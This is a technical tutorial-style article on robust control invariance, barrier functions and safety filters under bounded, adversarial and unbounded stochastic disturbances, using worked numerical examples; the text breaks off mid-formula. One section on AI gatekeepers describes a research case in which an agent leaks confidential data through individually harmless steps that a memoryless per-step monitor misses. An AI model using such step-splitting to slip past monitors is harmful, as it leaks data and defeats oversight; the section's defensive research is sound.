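# Robust invariance when disturbances and world dynamics cannot be bounded

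## What does an invariant prove, and what does it take for granted?

An invariant is a condition that, once true of a system, stays true at every later step. Computer scientists use invariants to prove that a program or network protocol never reaches a forbidden configuration. Control engineers use them to prove that a vehicle stays in its lane or that aircraft keep their distance. Invariants are useful in both fields because checking single steps is enough to prove something about an unlimited number of them. But the proof covers only the steps its author thought possible, so the author must first specify what the system can do and how large outside disturbances can be. Often nobody can do this with confidence, because noise may have no largest value, the equations of motion may be unknown, or the people around a machine may change their behaviour in response to it.

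### Basic terms

The *state* of a system is the set of variables that describe it and its surroundings at one moment. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on safety proofs for control systems, uses a model car whose state has five variables: two coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. The *safe set* contains the states that the specification permits. For the car, these are states with a position on the track, a speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second and a limited rate of turn. The *transition relation* is the assumed list of which state can follow which in one step. A *disturbance* is any influence on the next state that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind, an error in the equations or another driver's manoeuvre. The *disturbance set*, W, contains the disturbances that a proof allows for. The *horizon*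 is the number of steps over which the guarantee is claimed to hold, and it may be infinite.

Time is discrete throughout, as it is for a controller running on a computer. A real machine also moves between samples, and Wang and colleagues caution that safety during those intervals needs separate attention.

### The three conditions

An *inductive invariant* is a set of states, call it I, that meets three conditions:

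1. I contains every starting state.
2. No allowed step leads from a state in I to a state outside it.
3. I lies inside the safe set.

Safety follows by induction. By condition 1, the state at step 0 is in I. If the state at step k is in I, then by condition 2 the state at step k + 1 is too. So the state is in I at every step, and by condition 3 every state in I is safe. This argument holds for any number of steps, so the horizon can be infinite. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) also states the converse, that every safe system has an inductive invariant, because the set of all its reachable states is one. But for most interesting classes of system, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an inductive invariant exists.

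A true statement can fail condition 2. In *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy*, Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues (2026) give a small protocol in which a dealer and two players pass tokens. The second player starts with no token. The dealer can hand a token to the first player when the protocol is active, and can pick up new tokens when it is inactive. The first player can hand a token to the second at any time. The claim to prove is that the dealer and both players never all hold tokens at once.

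The claim is true but not inductive. It holds in a state where the protocol is inactive, both players hold tokens and the dealer has none, but one step later the dealer picks up a token and the claim is false. No run reaches this state, because the first player never receives a token in an inactive protocol, but a check of single steps does not use that fact. Frenkel and colleagues therefore prove the stronger statement that either the protocol is active and the dealer has no token, or at least one player has none. Every step preserves this statement, and it implies the original claim. Such a state is usually called a "counterexample to induction", which *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, defines as a state that satisfies the claim and has an allowed successor that does not.

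### An example with one variable

The role of the disturbance set shows most clearly in a system whose state is a single number x:

next x = 1.2x + u + w

The safe set is |x| ≤ 1. The controller chooses u, with |u| ≤ 0.6, and the disturbance w satisfies |w| ≤ W, where W here also denotes the largest allowed disturbance size. Without control or disturbance, x grows by a fifth at every step, so the controller has to keep pushing it back.

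Invariance is defined slightly differently for a system with a controller. A *robust control-invariant set* is a set in which the controller can keep the state for every disturbance in the disturbance set. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) gives the one-step test. For each state in the set, there must be an allowed control u, chosen before the disturbance w occurs, that keeps the next state in the set for every possible w.

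At W = 0.4, the whole interval from −1 to 1 is invariant. The controller u = −0.6x stays within its limit throughout the interval and makes the next state 1.2x − 0.6x + w = 0.6x + w, whose size is at most 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. At W = 0.41, the interval is no longer invariant, because even the strongest available push, u = −0.6, gives a worst next state from x = 1 of 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.41 = 1.01.

A smaller interval is still invariant. From x = 0.95 the worst next state at W = 0.41 is 1.14 − 0.6 + 0.41 = 0.95, so a controller can keep the state between −0.95 and 0.95 forever if it starts there. From x = 0.96, just outside the interval, the controller can guarantee safety only over a finite horizon. The excess over 0.95 can grow by a fifth each step, so the guarantee holds for eight steps but not for nine. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025)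 gives a formula for the size of disturbance above which no invariant set exists. For this example, that size is 0.5.

A *barrier function* expresses the same conditions as a real-valued function of the state, whose sign marks the invariant set. In *Control Closure Certificates* (2025), the function is at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones, and from any state where it is at most zero, some control keeps it at most zero at the next step. Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign and also limit how fast the function, h, may fall: its next value must be at least β(h), where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) requires this under the worst disturbance in the set. In the example, h(x) = 1 − |x| works. With u = −0.6x and W = 0.4, the next |x| is at most 0.6|x|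 + 0.4, so the next h is at least 0.6h, meaning the margin to the edge shrinks by at most 40% per step. A *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would violate the certificate, can test this inequality while the system runs.

### The premises

The calculation at W = 0.4 has no slack, and a small error in any of its premises breaks it.

| Premise in error | Worst next state from x = 1 |
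|---|---|
| None | 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.00 |
| Disturbance reaches 0.41 | 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.41 = 1.01 |
| Control reaches only 0.59 | 1.2 − 0.59 + 0.4 = 1.01 |
| Growth rate is 1.21 | 1.21 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.01 |

An error in the growth rate counts as a disturbance here. If the true rate is 1.21, the error adds 0.01x to the next state, which is at most 0.01 inside the safe set. The calculation also assumes that the controller knows x exactly, an assumption that Trodden and colleagues make explicitly.

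The proof establishes none of these premises. In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) posed the general problem of keeping an uncertain system in a region forever. He observed that the problem requires only the set of possible disturbances, not their probabilities, and he took that set as given. Oh and colleagues say that the disturbance set and the modelling assumptions together define the *operating domain*, the conditions under which the safety claims are meant to hold. Whether the real surroundings stay within that domain is an empirical question.

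Even a small chance of error in a premise can greatly weaken a guarantee over many steps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in a *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions change the world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors do no harm, but only the lower bound is guaranteed.

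### Why a larger disturbance set is the safer assumption

Assuming too many transitions does not invalidate an invariant, but assuming too few can. If I is an inductive invariant for a transition relation T, it is also one for any relation T′ whose steps all belong to T. Any step of T′ that begins in I is also a step of T, so it ends in I. Conditions 1 and 3 do not mention transitions, so they still hold. Saoud and Arcak state a version for systems with controls, in which a robust control-invariant set remains one if the disturbance set shrinks or the set of available controls grows. The controller can keep the control it had, because that control has no more possible outcomes than before.

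The reverse does not hold in general, as the step from W = 0.4 to W = 0.41 showed. An extra transition is harmless if it begins outside I or ends inside it, but a single extra transition from inside to outside breaks the invariant. If engineers overestimate the disturbances, any proof they find is still valid, but the controller will be more cautious, or they may find no invariant set at all. Underestimating the disturbances can leave them without a valid proof.

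Choosing W so large that nobody could object to it can leave nothing to prove. In the extreme case, any state can follow any state, so an invariant that contains one state must contain all of them. The only candidates are then the empty set, which contains no starting state, and the set of all states, which lies inside the safe set only if every state is safe. An unlimited w has this effect in the example, whatever the controller does. A stronger guarantee is possible only if the disturbance cannot affect part of the state. For instance, the controller can keep its own command within 0.6 under any w. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause.

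### Three ways a bound can be missing

Most practical cases lie somewhere between a trustworthy bound and total ignorance, and it makes a difference why the bound is missing.

Noise may have a known distribution but no bound on its size. If w in the example is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, it exceeds 0.4 in size about once in 16,000 steps, and it eventually exceeds every other finite W too. But the engineer can calculate from the distribution how often w exceeds each W, and so can use a probability in place of the bound. Wang and colleagues distinguish certificates that guarantee safety with a certain probability from robust ones, which guarantee it for every disturbance in a bounded set.

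With unknown dynamics there may be no such frequency to use. If the growth rate is unknown, the controller's error about it is the same at every step rather than drawn anew each time. The error may also be large. Above a rate of 1.6, the controller cannot hold x = 1 even without any disturbance. But each step also yields an observation of how x responds to u, so the controller can learn, provided that it does not fail before it has learned enough.

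The disturbance may also be an agent who responds to the controller. This alone does not invalidate a worst-case proof, because the one-step test already requires safety for every w after the controller has committed to u. Oh and colleagues note that this order gives the disturbance an informational advantage. The difficulty arises when nobody knows the range of the agent's options, or when the controller's presence changes that range. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, so a record of a million safe miles may no longer be good evidence about future miles. They suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and verifying safety for all of them, but the difficulty is then how to choose that set. Bertsekas let the disturbance set depend on the current state and control but not on earlier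 disturbances, so an agent whose options widen with experience fits his framework only if the state records that experience.

### Checking an AI's actions one at a time

Some proposals for AI safety rely on a *gatekeeper*, a checker that lets an AI system's action through only if it comes with an accepted safety argument. If the gatekeeper judges each action separately, its approvals guarantee lasting safety only when every approved action preserves an inductive invariant. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. Each action looks acceptable alone, but together they leak the data. A gatekeeper can catch this if the state includes the relevant history, in this case the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. On 72 test runs, a monitor that tracked such a state caught 94.7% of violations,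 compared with 52.6% for a language model that judged each step without memory. The comparison favours the monitor, because the same kind of rules produced both its states and the labels used to score it. The checker in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also judges each proposed tool call together with the whole trace before it. Blocking an action can also be unsafe. In the example, blocking the control (u = 0) at x = 1 sends the state to 1.2 even without a disturbance, so the gatekeeper needs a *fallback*, a simple trusted controller that takes over when the main one may no longer be safe. Even with a fallback, the gatekeeper checks only the effects that its world model includes, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can write an adequate model for a general AI.

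## How is a safe set found against a worst-case opponent, and when does none exist?

A fallback can protect a system only if it takes over in a state where some control still works, so its designer has to know which states those are. Testing a proposed interval is easy in the one-variable example, but in practice the engineer starts with only a safe set, a range of available controls and a disturbance set. The engineer must find the largest robust control-invariant set inside the safe set, or show that none exists.

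In a robust control-invariant set, every state has a control that keeps the next state in the set whatever the disturbance. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) point out in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* that the union of such sets is also robust control-invariant. From any state in the union, the controller can use a control that works for one of the original sets containing that state. So there is always a largest such set, though it may be empty.

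### Working backwards from the safe set

The method that Bertsekas gave in 1972 finds this set by elimination:

1. Call the safe set R₀.
2. Let R₁ contain the states of the safe set from which some allowed control sends every disturbed successor into R₀.
3. Let R₂ contain the states of the safe set from which some allowed control sends every disturbed successor into R₁, and continue in the same way.
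4. Stop if a round removes nothing. Otherwise take the limit of the shrinking sets.

One round is not enough, because a state may have been kept only because the controller could move the system from it to a state that the same round removed. After i rounds, Rᵢ contains exactly the states from which the controller can guarantee i safe steps.

In the one-variable example, next x = 1.2x + u + w with |u| ≤ 0.6, |w| ≤ W and safe set |x| ≤ 1. Take W = 0.45. Each Rᵢ is an interval from −rᵢ to rᵢ. To land inside it whatever w turns out to be, the controller must bring 1.2x + u to within rᵢ − 0.45 of zero. Its strongest push is 0.6, so it can do this when 1.2|x| is at most 0.6 + rᵢ − 0.45. The next half-width is therefore

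rᵢ₊₁ = (rᵢ + 0.15) / 1.2

The half-widths start at 1 and shrink to 0.958, 0.924, 0.895 and so on. Their distance from 0.75 falls by a sixth each round, so the intervals approach the largest invariant interval, ±0.75, but do not reach it in any finite number of rounds.

Bertsekas proved that a set is robust control-invariant exactly when a round of elimination leaves it unchanged. If the system has finitely many states, the procedure must end after finitely many rounds. With infinitely many states, a state can survive every round even though no controller can keep the system safe from there forever. Suppose the controller's first move is to choose any whole number n, after which the system runs safely for n steps and then fails. The controller can stay safe for any given number of steps by choosing a large enough n, so no round removes the starting state, but the system eventually fails whatever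 n is. Bertsekas gave examples of this failure and showed that compactness conditions exclude it. These conditions hold, for instance, when the dynamics are continuous, the disturbance is added to the next state, and the safe set and the set of controls are closed and bounded. The one-variable example meets all of these requirements.

He also showed that if any control law can keep the state in the region forever, a fixed rule that depends only on the current state can too, so the controller needs no memory.

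### The same problem as a game

"Safe for every w" means the same as "safe for the worst w", so we can imagine an opponent who picks the disturbance to cause a failure. This is useful even when the real disturbance, such as wind, has no intent, because it ensures that the calculation covers every disturbance in the set. The controller maximizes the state's margin from danger and the opponent minimizes it, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

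Its solution satisfies the discrete Isaacs equation, named after the game theorist Rufus Isaacs. Oh and colleagues write it in a form equivalent to

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

Here f(x, u, w) is the next state when the current state is x, the controller chooses u and the disturbance is w. The function g(x) is the present safety margin, positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. In the example, g(x) = 1 − |x|. V(x) is the smallest margin from now on if both sides play optimally. The inner part of the equation is the value of the next state after the controller picks the best u and the opponent answers with the worst w. The outer minimum includes the present margin because a safe future does not undo a present violation. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest robust control-invariant set.

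At W = 0.4, the solution inside the safe set is V(x) = 1 − max(|x|, 0.4). From x = 0 the present margin is 1, but the opponent can push the state to 0.4 whatever the controller does, so the best margin the controller can guarantee is 0.6. From x = 0.9 the controller can prevent the state from moving further out, so the value is the present margin of 0.1. At x = 1 the value is zero.

Starting with V = g and repeatedly applying the right-hand side solves the equation. The states with a non-negative value after i rounds are those in Rᵢ, so this is Bertsekas's elimination, but it also records the size of the margin. The equation can have more than one solution, and starting from g gives the largest, which is the correct one. For instance, 1 − max(|x|, 0.7) also satisfies the equation inside the safe set, but understates the margin near zero.

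### Who moves first, and who sees what

The maximum over u is outside the minimum over w because the controller moves first, as in the one-step test. Reversing the two would describe a controller that sees each disturbance before acting, which is a much easier problem. With W = 0.55 and x = 0.25, a controller that sees w = 0.55 in advance can choose u = −0.6, which makes the next state 0.3 + 0.55 − 0.6 = 0.25. It can keep the state within ±0.25 forever, and for any W up to 0.6 it can keep the state at exactly zero by choosing u = −w. A controller that moves first has no invariant set at W = 0.55, so a proof that uses the wrong order can certify a system that will fail. When the disturbance is another person, it may be unclear who moves first.

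Whether the opponent sees the control matters less. Suppose the controller hides its choice by tossing a coin between two controls. Every w in the disturbance set could still occur with either control, so a guarantee for every w requires both controls to be safe. Randomising may make failure less likely, but it cannot create a guarantee where no single control provides one.

Whether a controller can keep the state in a safe set also depends on how accurately it observes the state. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) considers keeping a system in a specified region when disturbances affect the observations as well as the dynamics. In the example at W = 0.5, any measurement error defeats the controller, because the disturbance alone spreads the possible next states over the whole of the largest invariant interval.

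### How the guarantee shrinks and then disappears

The following table shows the results of the same calculation for other values of W. The last column shows how many safe steps the controller can guarantee from x = 0, the best starting point.

| W | Largest invariant interval | Guaranteed safe steps from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | ±1 | unlimited |
| 0.45 | ±0.75 | unlimited |
| 0.50 | ±0.5 | unlimited |
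| 0.51 | none | 13 |
| 0.55 | none | 6 |
| 0.60 | none | 3 |

The interval shrinks steadily as W increases to 0.5, where the controller can still defend half of the safe set. Just above 0.5, the interval is empty.

Two requirements on an invariant interval ±r explain the sudden loss. The interval must be wide enough to contain the spread that the disturbance causes, since the controller cannot correct for w until the following step, so r ≥ W. It must also be narrow enough that the controller can keep the state inside when it starts at an edge. From x = r, the worst next state is 1.2r − 0.6 + W, which is at most r only if r ≤ 3 − 5W. As W grows, the lower limit on r rises and the upper limit falls. The limits meet at r = 0.5 when W = 0.5, and for larger W no interval satisfies both requirements.

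At W = 0.6, the opponent can force an exit from x = 0 in four steps:

- At x = 0, the controller can do no better than u = 0. The opponent pushes the state to 0.6.
- The state would grow to 0.72 by itself. The controller pushes back with its full 0.6, the opponent cancels this with w = 0.6, and the next state is 0.72.
- The same moves give 0.864.
- They then give 1.037, which is outside the safe set.

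Any other control makes the exit come at least as soon. The opponent only has to push outwards at full strength every time, which it can do because W limits each disturbance separately. An opponent whose total disturbance was limited would eventually have to stop, which allows guarantees of a different kind.

The finite horizons in the last column do not drop to zero at once. At W = 0.51 the controller can still guarantee 13 safe steps, which may be plenty for a short manoeuvre, but it can no longer guarantee permanent safety. This loss was hard to predict from the width of the invariant interval.

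In some systems, tracking the size of the certified region gives even less warning, because the region doesn't change as W increases until it vanishes. If the growth factor in the example is 0.8 instead of 1.2, so that x shrinks by itself, the whole safe interval is invariant up to W = 0.8, but no invariant set remains at W = 0.81.

### When no controller can exist

With several state variables, one usually discovers that no invariant set exists by running the elimination until no states are left. Trodden and colleagues derived formulas that can show this directly for linear systems. They fix the shape of the disturbance set, scale it by a factor α, and ask how large α must be to make robust control impossible.

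Their method reduces the problem to one variable. A linear system has certain combinations of its state variables that evolve almost separately. When such a combination ξ has a real growth factor λ, it satisfies

next ξ = λξ + v + ω

where v and ω are the effects of the control and the disturbance on ξ. The growth factor is an *eigenvalue* of the system. If the opponent can force ξ out of its permitted range, it can force the whole state out of the safe set, whatever the other variables do.

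Let s be the largest permitted size of ξ, c the largest push that the control can exert on ξ, and d the largest push from the disturbance set at scale 1. For a positive λ and symmetric limits, with λs greater than c, no controller can keep the state safe forever if

- α > c / (λd), when λ is at least 1;
- α > ((1 − λ)s + c) / d, when λ is less than 1.

The one-variable example has s = 1, c = 0.6 and d = 1. The first formula gives the threshold of 0.5 at λ = 1.2, and the second gives 0.8 at λ = 0.8. Trodden and colleagues also derive formulas for negative eigenvalues, where ξ changes sign from step to step, and for complex eigenvalues, where the state rotates.

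The size of the safe set appears only in the second formula. In an unstable system (λ above 1), a larger safe set gives the controller more time but does not raise the threshold. If the safe interval in the example were ±100, a disturbance of 0.51 would still eventually push the state out. The engineer would need a stronger actuator, a smaller disturbance or a slower growth rate. In a stable system, a larger safe set does raise the threshold, because the state's tendency to return gets stronger as it moves further out.

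An opponent can win by cancelling the control completely, which requires α to be at least c/d, or 0.6 in the example. Trodden and colleagues observe that the threshold for winning against an unstable system is lower than this by a factor of λ, so an opponent weaker than the controller can still win. At W = 0.51, the controller can push harder than the opponent at every step, but the opponent still wins because the system's own growth makes up the difference.

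The motivating case was a cyberattack in which an intruder adds false data to the control signal. Above the threshold, detecting the attack does not help, because no control the operator could send would keep the system safe. The intruder uses the same strategy as in the example, looking at the sign of ξ and pushing further in that direction.

One numerical example has two state variables with eigenvalues 1.2 and −1.5. The first variable may range over ±5 and the second over ±2, and the control lies between −0.5 and 1. At scale 1, the disturbance can be anything up to 1 in each variable. For the eigenvalue 1.2, the control's largest push is 0.441 and the disturbance's is 1.285, so the formula gives 0.441 / (1.2 × 1.285), or about 0.286. For the eigenvalue −1.5, it gives about 0.533. The smaller figure is the limit, so no controller can keep this system safe against disturbances larger than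 0.286 in each variable, even though the safe set is many times wider than that.

These formulas give sufficient conditions for impossibility, so a disturbance below the threshold may still be too large. In the two-variable example, the control can push with 0.441 in one direction but only 0.221 in the other, and the formula uses the larger figure. Applying the previous example's two width requirements to both edges together replaces that figure with the average, 0.331, and rules out every scale above about 0.215. Control is therefore impossible between 0.215 and 0.286, but the published formula does not detect this, and the exact threshold could be lower still. Trodden and colleagues compared their formulas with exact thresholds found by exhaustive search, and report that the formulas are sometimes tight and sometimes conservative. An engineer can use the formulas to reject a design quickly,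 but needs to find an invariant set to approve one.

### Computing an invariant set in practice

Every set the elimination procedure produces before the limit is too large, and in general none of them is invariant. At W = 0.45, for example, ten rounds leave the interval ±0.790. From its edge, the worst next state is about 0.798, so a controller that relied on this interval could let the state escape.

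Rungger and Tabuada correct this by running the elimination against a disturbance that is larger, by a small amount ρ, than the one they need to withstand. They stop when a round moves the boundary by no more than ρ. Under the original disturbance, the controller can then keep every successor inside the previous set with a margin of ρ, which is enough to keep it inside the present set too. The present set is therefore invariant for the original disturbance. With W = 0.45 and ρ = 0.01, the method stops after ten rounds with the interval ±0.748, which is safe to use and slightly smaller than the true maximum of ±0.75. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) takes a similar approach for nonlinear systems, using a graph algorithm.

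The correction fails when no set can tolerate the extra disturbance. At W = 0.5 the interval ±0.5 is invariant, but the elimination removes everything for any positive ρ. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) calls the amount of additional uncertainty that a set can tolerate its "robust invariance margin". This margin is zero at W = 0.5. A positive margin can absorb modelling and computation errors as well as outside disturbances.

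The other difficulty is the amount of computation. For linear systems with flat-sided constraints, a computer can represent each Rᵢ by its faces, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Rungger and Tabuada computed sets for a model rotorcraft with four state variables, up to ten obstacles and disturbances of up to a fifth of the maximum control acceleration. In these runs, the number of faces did not grow exponentially, and a single processor core was enough.

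For general nonlinear systems, the standard approach is to solve the Isaacs equation, or its continuous-time counterpart, on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with three variables needs a million points and one with six needs a trillion. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods are usually limited to fewer than six state variables.

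Accepting a simpler set makes the computation easier. Bertsekas showed in 1972 how to compute ellipsoidal invariant sets for linear systems. A single matrix describes an ellipsoid however many iterations the calculation takes, so the computation stays manageable. But an ellipsoid fits badly into a box-shaped safe set, and the method may leave out many states from which the controller could keep the system safe. His existence result also requires that the system can be stabilised and that the control limits are wide enough for the given disturbances.

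Wabersich and colleagues also restrict themselves to linear systems with convex constraints. They turn an existing invariant set into a barrier function, whose value at any state x is 1 minus the factor by which the set must be scaled for x to lie on its boundary. For the interval ±0.75, this gives h(x) = 1 − |x|/0.75. The method keeps the exact shape of the set and lets the engineer choose how early the safety filter should intervene. On an electric motor drive that needs a new control every 150 microseconds, the filter took at most 28.04 microseconds. A faster version uses a learned approximation, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

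Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start instead from a controller that already stabilises the system around a chosen target. They measure how far the system's path stays from the nearest constraint under bounded disturbances, and prove that this margin can serve as a robust barrier function. The safety filter can move the target as well as change the control. For linear systems they derive explicit formulas, so no grid is needed. However, the safe set depends on the initial controller and may leave out states that a better controller could keep safe.

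### Learning the barrier from an adversary

None of these methods can handle a walking robot whose dynamics are available only as a simulator. For such systems, Oh and colleagues train neural networks to play the safety game. One network, the controller, outputs controls, and a second, the opponent, outputs disturbances. A third, the critic, estimates the margin that will remain after a given state, control and disturbance. The controller learns to increase this estimate and the opponent learns to reduce it. The opponent receives the control as an input and learns faster than the controller, so that it stays close to a best reply.

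An opponent trained this way is good at exploiting one particular controller. A safety filter may choose controls that this controller would never use, so Oh and colleagues then train another opponent against controllers saved from many stages of several training runs. At runtime, the filter uses this opponent to generate a disturbance and the critic to estimate the margin that would remain. Among the controls that keep the estimated margin from falling too fast, it picks the one closest to the control intended for the task. This requires no equations of motion. According to the method's theory, a filter that uses the exact solution of the Isaacs equation keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in the largest robust control-invariant set.

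The test of the new filter used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The disturbance was a force of up to 50 newtons, applied anywhere on the torso in any direction, and a trial counted as a failure if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. In 50 trials against a trained opponent, the new filter kept the robot safe every time. The robot stayed safe in 38% of trials with a more traditional filter, which switches to a fallback only at the last moment, and in 16% with no filter.

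That last figure shows how much approximation can weaken a safety filter. With exact values, the last-moment filter would have the same guarantee as the new one. Oh and colleagues attribute its failures to errors in the learned networks, made worse by intervening so late. The new filter begins to correct the robot's course earlier, which leaves some room for such errors. This is a good reason to prefer it, but its guarantee still depends on exact values. Even if the trials were independent, 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6% per trial, at the 95% confidence level. All 50 were also against one trained opponent, while the original guarantee covered every disturbance in the set.

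Their other experiment shows that passing a test may prove little. It used an inverted pendulum, which is simple enough that the true maximal safe set can be computed on a grid, and the learned safe set came close to it. They compared the filter based on the learned set with two based on hand-designed barrier functions, one of which they knew to be invalid under the pendulum's torque limit. For each filter, they computed a worst-case disturbance and ran 20 trajectories from near the edge of its supposed safe set. All three filters passed every run, including the one with the invalid barrier.

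Oh and colleagues prove only a local result for the learned version. If the trained opponent does at least as much damage as any opponent with similar network parameters, then a filter condition that holds against the trained opponent also holds against those others. The result may not cover a disturbance that follows a very different pattern, even one that never exceeds 50 newtons. Because the damage is estimated by the critic, the result also does not protect against errors in the critic.

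Oh and colleagues suggest two ways to check a learned filter after training. One is statistical calibration on sampled runs, which can bound how often the filter fails under the sampled conditions. The other is to simulate the next few moments of the game while the robot is operating, and to intervene if the simulated robot reaches an unsafe state. This can catch some of the critic's mistakes, provided the simulator resembles the real robot and the simulated opponent is strong enough.

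## What can be promised when random disturbances have no known limit?

The guarantees so far have assumed a largest disturbance, which normally distributed (Gaussian) noise does not have. A designer can still limit the probability of failure over a finite number of steps, but that limit depends heavily on how often very large disturbances occur.

### Why the state eventually leaves the safe set

Suppose that from every state in the safe set, whatever the controller does, the next disturbance has probability at least p > 0 of pushing the state out of the set. The system then stays safe for N steps with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore zero for every starting state and every controller.

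In the one-variable example, next x = 1.2x + u + w with |u| ≤ 0.6 and safe set |x| ≤ 1. Let w be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The controller can do no better than aim the next state at zero, the point farthest from both edges. The state still leaves the safe set if |w| exceeds 1, which is five standard deviations and has probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so p is at least that large for any controller. The system leaves the safe set with probability at least 44% within a million steps and at least 99.7% within ten million.

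The actual risk is a little higher, because the controller cannot bring the state back to zero in one step when it is beyond ±0.5. Two large disturbances in a row can then push the state out even if neither exceeds 1. A controller that always steers as close to zero as possible fails at a rate of about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per step.

A stronger actuator would remove only this extra risk. Even with unlimited control, p would stay at 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, because w arrives after the controller has chosen u. In the worst-case analysis, a stronger actuator let the system tolerate larger disturbances forever, but here it cannot make permanent safety possible.

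Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) state in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that, under unbounded disturbances, a system leaves any bounded set with probability 1 over an infinite horizon. In *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) design controllers for an infinite horizon when the disturbance is bounded, but only for a finite horizon when it is unbounded.

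The argument needs a single positive p that holds throughout the safe set. Noise that multiplies the state has no effect at x = 0, and the system may settle there before a large disturbance arrives. Additive noise, the usual model for wind or sensor error, acts at every state.

### How the assumed tail sets the horizon

A horizon of a million steps may be enough in practice. At ten steps per second it lasts a little over a day, so a machine that runs for an hour at a time would rarely fail. But the figure of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ depends entirely on the assumption that the noise is Gaussian even at five standard deviations. The Student t distribution, a common model for data with occasional extreme values, has a similar bell shape but much heavier tails. The table compares the Gaussian with two Student t distributions with three degrees of freedom, one with the same scale parameter and one with the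 same standard deviation.

| Distribution of w | Smallest possible p | Exit within 100 steps, at least | Exit within 10,000 steps, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.000057% | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| Student t, scale 0.2 | 1.5% | 79% | over 99.99% |
| Student t, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.32% | 28% | over 99.99% |

With the Student t distribution at scale 0.2, the chance of an exit passes 50% after 45 steps. Matching its standard deviation to the Gaussian's lowers p, but p is still more than 5,000 times as large as with the Gaussian.

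It is hard to tell from ordinary data which row applies. The Gaussian produces a disturbance of at most 0.2 in 68% of steps and the first Student t distribution in 61%, so the two are similar near the centre. The difference that matters is beyond 1, where an engineer may have no observations. Even three million independent disturbances with none above 1 would show only, at the 95% confidence level, that such values occur less than about once in a million steps.

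### Random noise with a known limit

Permanent safety becomes possible again if the noise has a limit, even when nobody knows its distribution. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove exactly when. They consider a system whose controller is already fixed, so that the next state is a known, continuous function of the present state and the disturbance. The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution. That distribution may be unknown, but it must fill a known, closed and bounded disturbance set W, meaning that values arbitrarily close to every point of W have positive probability. The safe set must also be closed and bounded. Two statements are then equivalent:

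- The safe set contains a non-empty robust invariant set, one that no disturbance in W can make the state leave.
- From at least one starting state, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever.

The first statement implies the second because a system that starts in an invariant set stays there with probability 1. The converse is more surprising, because it means that random noise is eventually as dangerous as disturbances chosen by an opponent.

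The elimination procedure from the previous section gives one way to see why. If no invariant set exists, the procedure removes every state within some finite number n of rounds. So from every safe state, some sequence of at most n disturbances forces an exit. Because the dynamics are continuous, any sequence close enough to that one also forces an exit, and the noise has a positive probability of producing such a sequence. Since the safe set is closed and bounded, this probability has a positive minimum p. The system therefore survives each block of n steps with probability at most 1 − p, and the argument at the start of this section applies to blocks instead of single steps.

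In the one-variable example, the largest W with an invariant set was 0.5. If the noise fills the range ±0.51, every continuous control law therefore fails eventually, with probability 1. The theorem does not give the time to failure. Starting from x = 0, an exit takes at least 14 steps, and most of the disturbances must be close to full strength in the same direction. If the noise is evenly spread over its range, failure would take far longer than any machine lasts. Conversely, a positive probability of permanent safety may be too small to be useful, so Wu and colleagues also show how to use samples to compute a lower bound on it.

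Their method has two parts. The first computes a robust invariant set S from the dynamics and W alone. The second certifies states outside S from which the system will probably reach S without leaving the safe set. It uses M sampled disturbances to look for a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe set and grows by at least a factor γ > 1 at every step taken outside S. Outside S, h cannot exceed its maximum there, H, so a state that starts with h ≥ β must reach S within K = ⌊log(H/β)/log γ⌋ + 1 steps.

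The search enforces this growth only for the sampled disturbances, so a new one may break it. If h depends linearly on m adjustable coefficients, Wu and colleagues require

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

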